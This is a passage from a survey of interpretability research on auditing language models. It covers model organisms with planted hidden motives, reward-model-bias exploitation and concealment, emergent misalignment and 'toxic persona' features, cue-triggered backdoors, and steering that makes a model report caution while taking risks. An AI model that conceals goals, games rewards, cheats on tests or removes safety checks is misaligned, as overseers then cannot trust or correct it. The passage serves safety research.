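Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

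At first, copies of the model cannot interpret activations, and the verbalizer produces nonsense. The researchers therefore start by training both parts on summaries of the text that led to each activation. Another Claude model writes these summaries when prompted to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This training brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

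This procedure rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true, and the verbalizer often invents details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the text. A model organism is useful here because claims about what a model believes can't be checked that way.

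The model under investigation was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. It was first trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal this. An AI agent then investigated the model, and succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited these biases.

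Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that agents with an NLA and no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions that linked the habit to known reward model biases. A sparse autoencoder yielded a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward model bias.

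The gain is real but small, since the agents still failed more than five times out of six. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the model organism, so it could have recalled the invented study from its own weights instead of reading it from the activation. The choice of layer affected the descriptions, which counts against this explanation. An NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The researchers chose the successful layer because earlier work on this model organism had located a reward-model-bias feature there, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not have that information.

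### From a useful reading to a successful audit

A tool can reveal a trait without helping an investigator identify it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and sometimes had one extra tool. The agent succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

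Chatting alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which had a second language model write many opening passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. It did not use activations. The five tools that did were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates an activation from the middle of the network into likely next words. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

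| How the target learned the behaviour | Milder training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | Fell by 3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Roughly unchanged | Fell by 3.8 points |

These changes average about zero across the four groups, so the tools did not help the agent overall. This is largely because of one tool, which steered the target towards honesty. It made the target report faults it did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The other four tools average about 3 points above chatting alone.

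Sheshadri and colleagues also looked at why good evidence did not lead to more successes. One target was trained to cheat on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The tool did better on a model biased against AI regulation, raising successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, though two of the tools that only sampled text reached 15.

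None of the activation tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The sparse autoencoder, activation oracle and logit lens all read activations from 50 generic prompts, and the trait may well have been inactive on all of them. Auditing the Bird Labs model as a free customer poses the same difficulty. Asking the target to write the user's side of a conversation did work. The target wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the trait in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

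These results are compatible with the success of NLAs on Claude Haiku. Sheshadri and colleagues counted how often an agent identified a behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs did not significantly increase the number of behaviours their agent identified, but did help it connect behaviours it could already see to the knowledge behind them.

### How planted traits differ from natural ones

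A planted trait is probably easier to read than one that emerges by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, while a natural trait might be more diffuse. In their tests, success also depended heavily on how the trait was planted. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group a natural trait would resemble more.

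The way the model organisms in the lie-detection tests were trained also affects their reasoning. They were trained to imitate a model that followed written instructions, and they sometimes reason as though those instructions were still in the prompt. Before denying that it invents citations, one of them reasons that "the context strictly requires me to deny this behavior", though the prompt contains no such requirement. A probe that detects its lies may therefore be detecting the state of obeying an order to lie. A model that had picked up a bad habit during ordinary training would have no such order to obey. It might also not mention the habit in its reasoning, in which case the filter used in these tests would have excluded it.

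Hollinsworth and colleagues studied a somewhat more natural trait, one that nobody had planted for an experiment. They used models developed in China, which sometimes give false answers about politically sensitive events. On all but the smallest of the six models, every probe separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The self-report method scored between 0.70 and 0.96 on the Qwen models, so here the probes provided information beyond the model's own answer.

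However, the evidence about belief is weaker in this case. Another language model scored the answers, and the researchers used only those it rated clearly false or clearly truthful, leaving out at least 81% of each model's answers. The truthful answers came from 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, depending on the model, so a probe could have improved its score by detecting which question was asked. A model might also have learned the official account as fact, in which case repeating it would be an error and not a lie.

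## Features compared before and after harmful fine-tuning

Some traits fall between planted and natural ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to write insecure code without warning the user. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which nobody had planned. They called this emergent misalignment. Researchers can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same questions and look for what changed inside.

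### Finding the toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on insecure code and on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions, and another model graded the answers for malicious intent or for promoting illegal or unethical acts. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user who needs money quickly asks for ten ideas. The original GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables, while the version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on correct advice did not cause this misalignment.

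To find out what had changed, the researchers took four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, then ran it on the original and fine-tuned models' activations for the 44 questions.
2. For each feature, they subtracted its average activation before fine-tuning from its average afterwards. They kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
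3. They steered with each of the 1,000, and kept the strength low enough that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misaligned and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less so.
4. They read the texts on which these ten features were most active.

The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named "toxic persona", had the tenth-largest increase. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as two German airmen laughing about their raids on England. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's rules, especially those that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character. It distinguished these role-play jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96. When the researchers steered GPT-4o with it, the model answered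 like a comically evil character. Most of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or fiction.

The toxic persona feature is a real counterpart to the villain's-speech pattern in the example of the parent and the medicine. It fits text in which a villain is speaking, but fine-tuning made it more active on questions with no villain, such as a request for help with a hangover. A few of the 44 questions invite some drama, such as one about ruling the world, but they cannot explain the increase because both models received the same questions.

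Wang and colleagues also have evidence about why training would activate this feature. When they steered the original model with it, the answers in every bad-advice dataset became more predictable to the model, and those in almost every good-advice dataset became less predictable. Adopting a character the model already knows is therefore an easy way for it to get better at producing bad advice, but it also takes on the character's other habits.

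### A warning before the behaviour changes

The increase in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The researchers had selected this feature partly because it rose in nine of the misaligned models, so some of that separation was expected. A second ranking is more informative because it did not use the 44 questions. When the researchers compared activations on examples from the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, and three sarcasm features were also in the top 100. An auditor who didn't know what misbehaviour to expect could have read through the top 100, but would still have had to work out which features mattered.

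The feature also became substantially more active before the behaviour changed, when only 5% of the training examples were malicious and the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above 0% only when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Another version of GPT-4o, trained to cheat on coding tests, also scored 0% even though its toxic persona feature was more active. In other tests, this model deceived users and removed safety checks more often than a version that had not learned to cheat.

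In that case the feature was right and the 44 questions had failed to detect something. The meaning of the rise at 5% is less clear. A score of 0% depends partly on the grader, and Wang and colleagues used a stricter one than Betley and colleagues did. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that rates of emergent misalignment change substantially when the same answers are scored with different judges or thresholds.

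Further training seemed to repair the models quickly. After 120 examples of secure code, the misalignment of the insecure-code model fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The toxic persona feature's activation also fell, but after the health advice it stayed above its original level. Subtracting the feature almost eliminated misalignment in the insecure-code model but worked less well on the model trained on bad legal advice.

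In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples also seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but this was largely an artefact of response lengths in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and repair them. They also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of emergent misalignment.

### Features that rise and features that matter

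A feature can become much more active without affecting the answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore rank features by their estimated influence instead, and need only one model to do so. They take a prompt to which the model sometimes responds well and sometimes badly. For a given response, they estimate a feature's influence at each token of the prompt:

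δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how the model's loss on the response changes with the activation, where a lower loss means a more probable response. If moving one unit along d lowers the loss by 0.2, and the activation is 3 units above average in that direction, then δ = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. A feature that could lower the loss by 0.5 per unit but is at its average value gets a δ of 0. To score highly, a feature has to make the response more probable and be unusually active on the prompt. This partly addresses the problem that Che and Li found with steering, where a feature had large effects only at strengths it never normally reaches. The estimate assumes that the effect is linear, so it can be far off when it isn't.

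The researchers then subtract the δ for a good response from the δ for a bad response to the same prompt, and average the differences over many pairs. Because the prompt is the same, a is identical and only g differs. The method can therefore identify features that favour bad responses in general, but it can't show why one particular run went wrong.

The researchers applied the method to 35 pairs of responses from a model trained on inaccurate health information. More of the method's top 100 features could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than of the 100 features whose activation changed most. They also analysed 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have. The same feature ranked first in both cases, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers named it "provocative" because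 it is most active on heated political argument, and an auditor looking only for features that represent villains could easily have missed it. Such a feature is appropriate for an angry opinion piece but not for a reply to a user who wants a belief confirmed.

Fine-tuning can also weaken features that are appropriate to the context. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The largest drop was in a feature the researchers call the "assistant persona". It is most active on instructional explanations in web text and on the marker that opens the assistant's reply in chats. When the researchers steered the misaligned models to restore it, misalignment and incoherence both fell below 1% in every model. Suppressing features of this kind in the original model mostly did little harm. OpenAI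 concludes that the toxic features drive misalignment while the assistant features protect against it. If so, a monitor that detects only misplaced concepts would miss the weakening of appropriate ones.

### The same features in open models

In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), Arditi and Chen partly replicated the work on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. After they trained the models on bad medical advice, the features that increased included one for jailbreaks that request an evil character and one for fictional villains such as Sauron. Ablating ten such features at a single layer reduced misaligned answers significantly, but not to zero. Unexpectedly, the ten features chosen in Llama also increased considerably after training on good data, though less than after bad data. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore may not separate the effects of harmful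 fine-tuning from those of fine-tuning in general.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, avoid this mistake by comparing two fine-tuned versions of each model:

shift = average activation after bad advice − average activation after good advice

The researchers fine-tuned four open models on data about medicine, law and security. Harmful fine-tuning made 17 to 35% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after good fine-tuning. The researchers then selected 126 features whose descriptions seemed relevant from those that had shifted most. Only 25 of these caused misalignment when added to an aligned model. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, caused it in 62% of answers, compared with 35% for the most misaligned fine-tuned version of that model.

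The researchers also steered three of the models with randomly chosen features from the same lists. These caused coherent misalignment at average rates of 0.06 to 0.20%, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the selected features. Reading the descriptions therefore helped, even though four in five selected features did not cause coherent misalignment. The size of a feature's shift did not predict how well it steered the model, which supports Dupre la Tour and Mossing's case for measuring influence.

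To see where these features might come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that activated the features most. They used an open collection because the models' own training data is not public. Many of these top documents were about dark fictional characters, domination or coercion, while others were sarcastic opinion pieces on many subjects. Blogs and fan sites were common sources.

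Training on such documents alone caused little misalignment. After the researchers cleaned them up and paired them with matching questions, the most misaligned model gave 4.6% misaligned answers, and 32% of its answers were incoherent. The effect was larger when GPT-4o-mini used the documents as inspiration for new questions and answers. Gemma 3 27B, trained on these, gave 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with 4.0% when the inspiration came from random documents. The subject matter therefore contributed, but so did the question-and-answer format or the language model's phrasing, and the experiment could not separate those two.

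One interpretation in the paper is that fine-tuning takes a persona the model learned from such texts and binds it to the assistant's role. On this interpretation, the model represents villains correctly but wrongly applies that representation to the assistant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the claim that the persona exists before fine-tuning, since it extracts the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning. But the web search shows only which texts activate the features, not that the models learned the features from those texts.

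In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), blocking the features during training reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six subjects, but the misalignment could return despite the block.

### Models that only look repaired

All these comparisons depend on the prompts researchers use. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models that had been treated with common remedies for emergent misalignment. The models behaved well on standard questions but often misbehaved when a prompt contained a cue resembling the harmful training data.

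| Training | Cue in the test prompt | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish and poisonous | The user is bored on a fishing trip, not a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o on helpful chats mixed with 20% insecure code | Format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful chats | Format the answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
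| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | The answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The fish result comes from a single question, the worst of the three that the paper highlights. The third row is weak evidence of danger, because retraining had removed nearly all of the misbehaviour even with the cue. The second row is much more worrying. GPT-4o showed almost no misbehaviour without the cue, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code, but with the cue it also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, as broadly as in ordinary emergent misalignment.

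Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that training is less likely to change the model's general character. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this largely stopped the model from calling itself Hitler when tested without such an instruction. With the instruction, it did so nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. In some runs, the model called itself Hitler even when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

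Other groups have found similar effects, though their size varies. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every cue that resembled the training prompt raised misalignment, while the same cues had made no difference before the model was trained on risky advice. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers among 721 under harmless cues, in line with the low rate in the original. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), a further round of training reduced misalignment to 4% or less on every test prompt except the most openly malicious kind.

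### What ordinary prompts would miss

An auditor could miss a model that takes on its toxic persona only when the prompt contains a coding template, just as they could miss the one that promoted Bird Labs only to enterprise customers. The feature could be at its normal level on all 44 of Wang and colleagues' questions. Including a few prompts with the right cue might not help much, because the method averages over prompts. If one prompt in 44 contained the cue and raised the feature by 2.2 units, the average would rise by only 0.05.

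Two of Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the feature might still reveal misalignment that a behavioural test misses. It rose on ordinary questions when only 5% of the training data was bad, and it stayed slightly raised after retraining on health advice, though in both cases the models' behaviour looked clean or nearly clean. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code were misaligned when the prompt asked for a Python string. The feature's rise at 5% may therefore have reflected misaligned behaviour that the 44 questions couldn't trigger. This is a conjecture, since the two groups mixed the bad code with different harmless data and nobody took both measurements on the same model.

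A direct test would measure the feature in both models, with and without the cue. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses this design for backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that someone has deliberately tied to a trigger. The paper applies it to the model's output, but the same calculation works for a feature's average activation z:

interaction = (z_tuned,cue − z_tuned,plain) − (z_original,cue − z_original,plain)

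Suppose the toxic persona feature has an average activation of 0.1 in both models on plain prompts. With the cue, the average rises to 0.3 in the original model and 1.5 in the fine-tuned model. Comparing the models on plain prompts would show no difference, but the cue raises the activation by 1.4 in the fine-tuned model and 0.2 in the original, so the interaction is 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2. Subtracting the original model's increase matters because a cue can slightly activate a feature in a healthy model too.

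No published study seems to have compared the toxic persona feature before and after harmful fine-tuning in a conditionally misaligned model. Dubiński and colleagues' main experiments measured only behaviour. The closest evidence comes from work on planted backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares sparse autoencoder features in a clean and a backdoored model, but it runs both models on prompts that contain the trigger, and an auditor would not usually know the trigger.

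*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that prompts close to the trigger can be enough to reveal a hidden behavior. One model had a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession gave an anomaly score 6.09 standard deviations above the average for harmless cases, and prompts showing obsession with other fictional franchises gave 5.01. An auditor who tried a wide range of subjects might therefore notice a hidden persona without guessing its exact cue. This would probably work for the fish recipes, where any mention of the sea is close to the trigger, but it is less promising for the Hitler persona, which some models adopted after instructions that shared only a few words with the one used in training.

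## Experiments that change the representation and watch the behaviour

A feature that becomes more active after harmful fine-tuning may cause the misbehaviour or merely accompany it. To find out which, researchers keep the prompt the same and change the model's activations as it runs. They can strengthen the feature (steering) to test whether that is enough to produce the misbehaviour, or remove it (ablation) to test whether the misbehaviour depends on it.

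### What counts as a fair comparison

Almost any hard enough push changes what a language model writes, so a change after steering means little by itself. The usual control is to push equally hard in random directions. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used eight random directions for each model and added them at the same layers as the directions under test. They scaled each push by how much the model's activations normally vary along the direction in question. For every direction, they measured

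effect = outcome after adding the direction − outcome after subtracting it

and divided this by the standard deviation of the same quantity for the random directions. An effect counted only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average, in the intended direction. Suppose random pushes change the number of cards a model turns over in a gambling game by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A direction for risk-taking would then have to change it by more than 0.7 cards.

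Random directions are a fairly easy control to beat. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction the model uses, so the model may largely ignore it. Directions for real but unrelated concepts are a harder test. Gemma's emotion vectors looked less special when Fomin and colleagues compared them with vectors for cats and weather.

Ablation needs a control that removes an equal number of random directions, but even with this control the result can mislead. Kocielnik and colleagues steered models that were answering questionnaires, and at the same time removed twelve directions for surface cues such as wording, quantities and answer format. This eliminated the steering effect, whereas removing random directions left 99% of it. However, removing the twelve surface-cue directions also changed the models' answers when there was no steering,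 so the models may simply have lost some of their ability to fill in a questionnaire.

A test that swaps one concept for another is harder to pass by accident, because the researcher has to predict which new answer will appear. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". When they suppressed its features for Texas and activated its features for California, it wrote "Sacramento", which general damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce.

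The location of the intervention also matters. In another of their experiments, Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break before that line, and steering them changed the rhyme only when applied at that token. Someone who steered only at other tokens would have found no effect and might have concluded that Claude doesn't plan its rhymes.

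### The circuit for familiar names

The same paper describes a circuit that helps determine whether Claude answers a question about a person or says that it can't. To find circuits, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million features that approximately reproduce the original's computations. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influence which, and grouped related features by hand. The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. They fixed the groups before measuring any effects, then tested the hypothesis by changing the features in Claude itself.

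Michael Batkin is a name that Claude does not recognise. Given the bare sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no sign of a conversation, Claude continues with "Pickleball". That is a reasonable guess at how such a sentence might continue. When a user asks which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologises and says it can't find a record of him. The graphs suggest that the following parts produce the difference:

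- Features that are active in any conversation with a user activate a group of "can't answer" features. Declining is therefore the default.
- Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, activate the "can't answer" features further.
- Features for known people and known answers suppress both of these groups. The name Michael Jordan activates them, and Claude answers "Basketball".

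Most of the intervention results were consistent with this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed these features on the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified".

The circuit can also misfire without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote Lindsey and colleagues' paper, Claude said it could not confidently name one. Several of the features from the Jordan question were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. After the researchers strongly suppressed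 the active features, Claude declined the Karpathy question too.

This is one of the best examples of a representation that is wrong for its context, but it is unclear which representation is wrong. Karpathy is a familiar name, so a feature that represents "I recognise this person" is correct, while one that represents "I know the answer" is wrong. If all the active features track familiarity, then each is correct and the error lies in how the rest of the model uses them. Questions about obscure facts in the lives of famous people could help to distinguish these possibilities. A feature for known answers should be less active when someone asks what Michael Jordan had for breakfast on a particular day than when someone asks about his sport.

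The circuit is also incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, although the graph suggests it might. The interventions that did work were often much stronger than the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Che and Li ran into the same difficulty with their unknown-entity feature. The Karpathy test is better evidence than most because it started from a mistake Claude made on its own and from features that were already active. But it is a single prompt, and the researchers chose their case studies from their successes. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

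### A classifier that reads gender instead of profession

Lindsey and colleagues could recognise the Karpathy error because anyone can look up who wrote a paper. A misused representation is harder to find when every answer is correct. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), in *Sparse Feature Circuits* and tested it on a classifier that they expected to go wrong.

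The classifier's task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could score perfectly by looking only at gender. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. To find out what the classifier relied on, they estimated each sparse autoencoder feature's influence:

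influence = loss with the feature set to 0 − loss with the feature as it is

If setting a feature for the word "she" to zero raises the loss on a nurse's biography from 0.1 to 0.9, the feature's influence is 0.8. Calculating each feature's influence separately would be slow, so the researchers approximated it from gradients. The resulting circuit had 67 features.

A human then judged whether a classifier of professions should need each feature, based on the passages from a large text collection that activated it most and the words whose probability it affected most. The human judged 55 of the 67 features unnecessary, many of which had to do with gender. The researchers set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "agreement with gender" is how often the classifier's answer would be right if it were a guess at the person's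 gender, so 50% means that the answer carries no information about gender.

| Classifier | Correct on profession | Agreement with gender | Correct in the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Without them, then retrained on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without 55 features chosen using labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
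| Without 55 neurons chosen using labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The second row is the main result. Removing the features raised accuracy by 26.6 percentage points, even though nobody used biographies of male nurses or female professors to choose them. For the fourth and fifth rows, the researchers used the labels of the balanced data to pick the components that contributed most to agreement with gender. Removing 55 neurons chosen this way helped much less, so the gain does not come just from deleting 55 components. Removing the features a human chose worked as well overall as removing those chosen with labels, and better in the worst group.

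The gender features correctly indicated that a biography was about a woman, and the language model needs them to choose between "he" and "she". They were wrong only for this task, because a person had decided that a classifier of professions should ignore gender.

### Classifiers that behave identically

Marks has since treated this as one case of a more general problem. Suppose that two classifiers give the same answer on every input that researchers can label:

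C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in the labelled set

Two models give the same answers now, but only one reaches them in the intended way, and they will disagree on harder inputs later. The task is to work out from their activations which one to trust. This matters for safety because, on everything developers can check, a model that does what they want may look the same as one that does whatever they will approve of.

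The professions were a simple case because a feature for female pronouns is easy to recognise. Marks gives two harder cases. In the first, one classifier detects true statements and the other detects statements that clever people believe. Marks expects that researchers could find the features each classifier relies on but would completely fail to judge them, because a feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to clever people" are active on the same passages. Herrmann and Levinstein had the same worry about "true and believed by most Westerners".

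In the second, one classifier predicts whether a vault is secure and the other predicts whether the vault's cameras will show it as secure. Marks is more hopeful about this case. The classifier that predicts what the cameras will show has to depend on camera features for every input, while the other doesn't, so an investigator has something definite to look for. A reader who replied to Marks suggests watching for features that track how clever the questioner is. A model could reasonably use these features to phrase its answer, but it would be a warning sign if they changed the answer itself.

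Whether SHIFT solved even the easy version is disputed. Marks and colleagues stress that they used no extra labelled data, but they did use extra unlabelled text to train the sparse autoencoders and interpret the features. A collection that large surely contains male nurses and female professors. One objection is that those passages let the human see that a feature tracks gender and not profession, so the method had some access to the cases it was supposed to do without. Marks replies that the biographies alone would have worked nearly as well, because some features are active only on female pronouns, which is visible in any text. The biographies could not strictly rule out a feature that responds to "she" only when "she" is a nurse. Marks considers that hypothesis odd, but grants that subtler cases could be harder.

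Marks is probably right about pronouns, but the odd hypothesis is the one that matters when a representation is wrong for its context. An auditor who finds the villain's-speech pattern active during a parent's question about medicine needs to know whether the pattern responds to villains, to doses of any kind, or to doses only when the speaker means harm. Labelled conversations with parents can't distinguish these possibilities, so the auditor would need other texts, including some in which a villain talks about the weather.

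### When the answer does not depend on the probe's direction

In the professions test, the researchers' reading of the features matched what happened when they removed them, but the two do not always match. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to play a European scholar living in 1500, and then asked them about claims that people believed at the time and that we now know are false. The models called 3 to 6% of these claims true without the persona and 41 to 89% true with it.

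Linear probes for truth shifted along with the answers, and rated the old falsehoods as more true than before. The persona may therefore change what the model represents as true. Ghosh tested whether this representation produces the answers by removing the probes' truth directions from the activations. The persona's effect shrank by only 0 to 13%. If a model went from calling 5% of the falsehoods true to calling 65% true under the persona, a 13% reduction would remove about 8 of those 60 points and leave it at 57%.

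Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. Its readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but it accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect. The probe would therefore be useful for predicting the answers, but changing what it reads would do little to correct them.

The result has at least two possible explanations. The answer may come from another feature of the persona, such as a general tendency to speak as a scholar of 1500 would, with the truth reading as a by-product. Ghosh favours something like this. The same information may instead reach the answer by a route that the removal missed. Ghosh, who used only linear probes, is fairly confident of the effect but less confident of the mechanism.

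The truth direction may also differ between personas. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a trait such as assertiveness has a different direction in different personas, and that probes and steering may work less well outside the standard assistant persona. If truth varies in the same way, a direction found in the ordinary assistant would be partly the wrong one to remove from the scholar. It can't be entirely wrong, since the probes still followed the persona.

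### What a model reports and what it does

Kocielnik and colleagues found a different kind of separation, between how a model describes itself and what it chooses. They steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters while the models either played gambling games or filled in questionnaires. In the games, a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon and can lose everything by going too far. The questionnaires were a general personality inventory and a survey about willingness to take risks. The models did the two tasks separately, so their questionnaire answers could not influence their play.

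The steering directions came from four kinds of source. To get the direction based on a model's own choices, for example, the researchers compared the model's activations on game boards where it would turn over many cards with those on boards where it would turn over few. The table gives median effects, measured against random directions as described above, so an effect below 3.5 is indistinguishable from that of a random direction.

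| Source of the direction | Effect on the games | Effect on the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 6.2 | 33.4 on the risk survey, 6.9 on personality |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a person who takes risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles that never mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering with a description of a risk-taker made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but did not make them gamble more. In 40 combinations of method, model and game, neither kind of description had an effect on behaviour that passed the threshold. Steering with directions derived from the models' own choices changed how they played in all 16 combinations but hardly changed their questionnaire answers.

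Instructions seemed to affect both, but this was partly due to surface cues in their wording. An instruction such as "Flip as many cards as possible" also contains the idea of a large quantity, and a model could follow that without any tendency towards risk. When the researchers removed the twelve directions for surface cues from the steering direction, it kept 32% of its effect on the games, and this remaining effect did not pass the threshold at any strength. After the same removal, the directions from the models' own choices kept 74% of their effect.

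Because the two sets of directions are nearly at right angles, it is possible to combine them:

v = normalise[(1 − β) B + s β S]

B is a direction that changes behaviour, and S is one that changes self-description. β sets the balance between them, and s is either +1 or −1. With s = +1, the model's self-description and behaviour moved the same way in 91% of cases. With s = −1, they moved in opposite ways in 77% of cases overall and at least 69% in every model. Someone with access to the weights could therefore make a model report more caution while it takes more risks.

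A direction from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other game, so it looks more like a habit of turning over cards than a general willingness to take risks. The evidence therefore doesn't show that these models have a hidden tendency to take risks that their self-descriptions fail to reveal, and they may have no such general tendency. Either way, an auditor can't substitute a steering result on what a model says about itself for a test of what it does.

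### Emotion concepts in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports what may be the best-known steering results on a widely used model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers looked for representations of 171 emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged its activations over those stories, and subtracted the average over all emotions. To reduce irrelevant signals, they also removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text.

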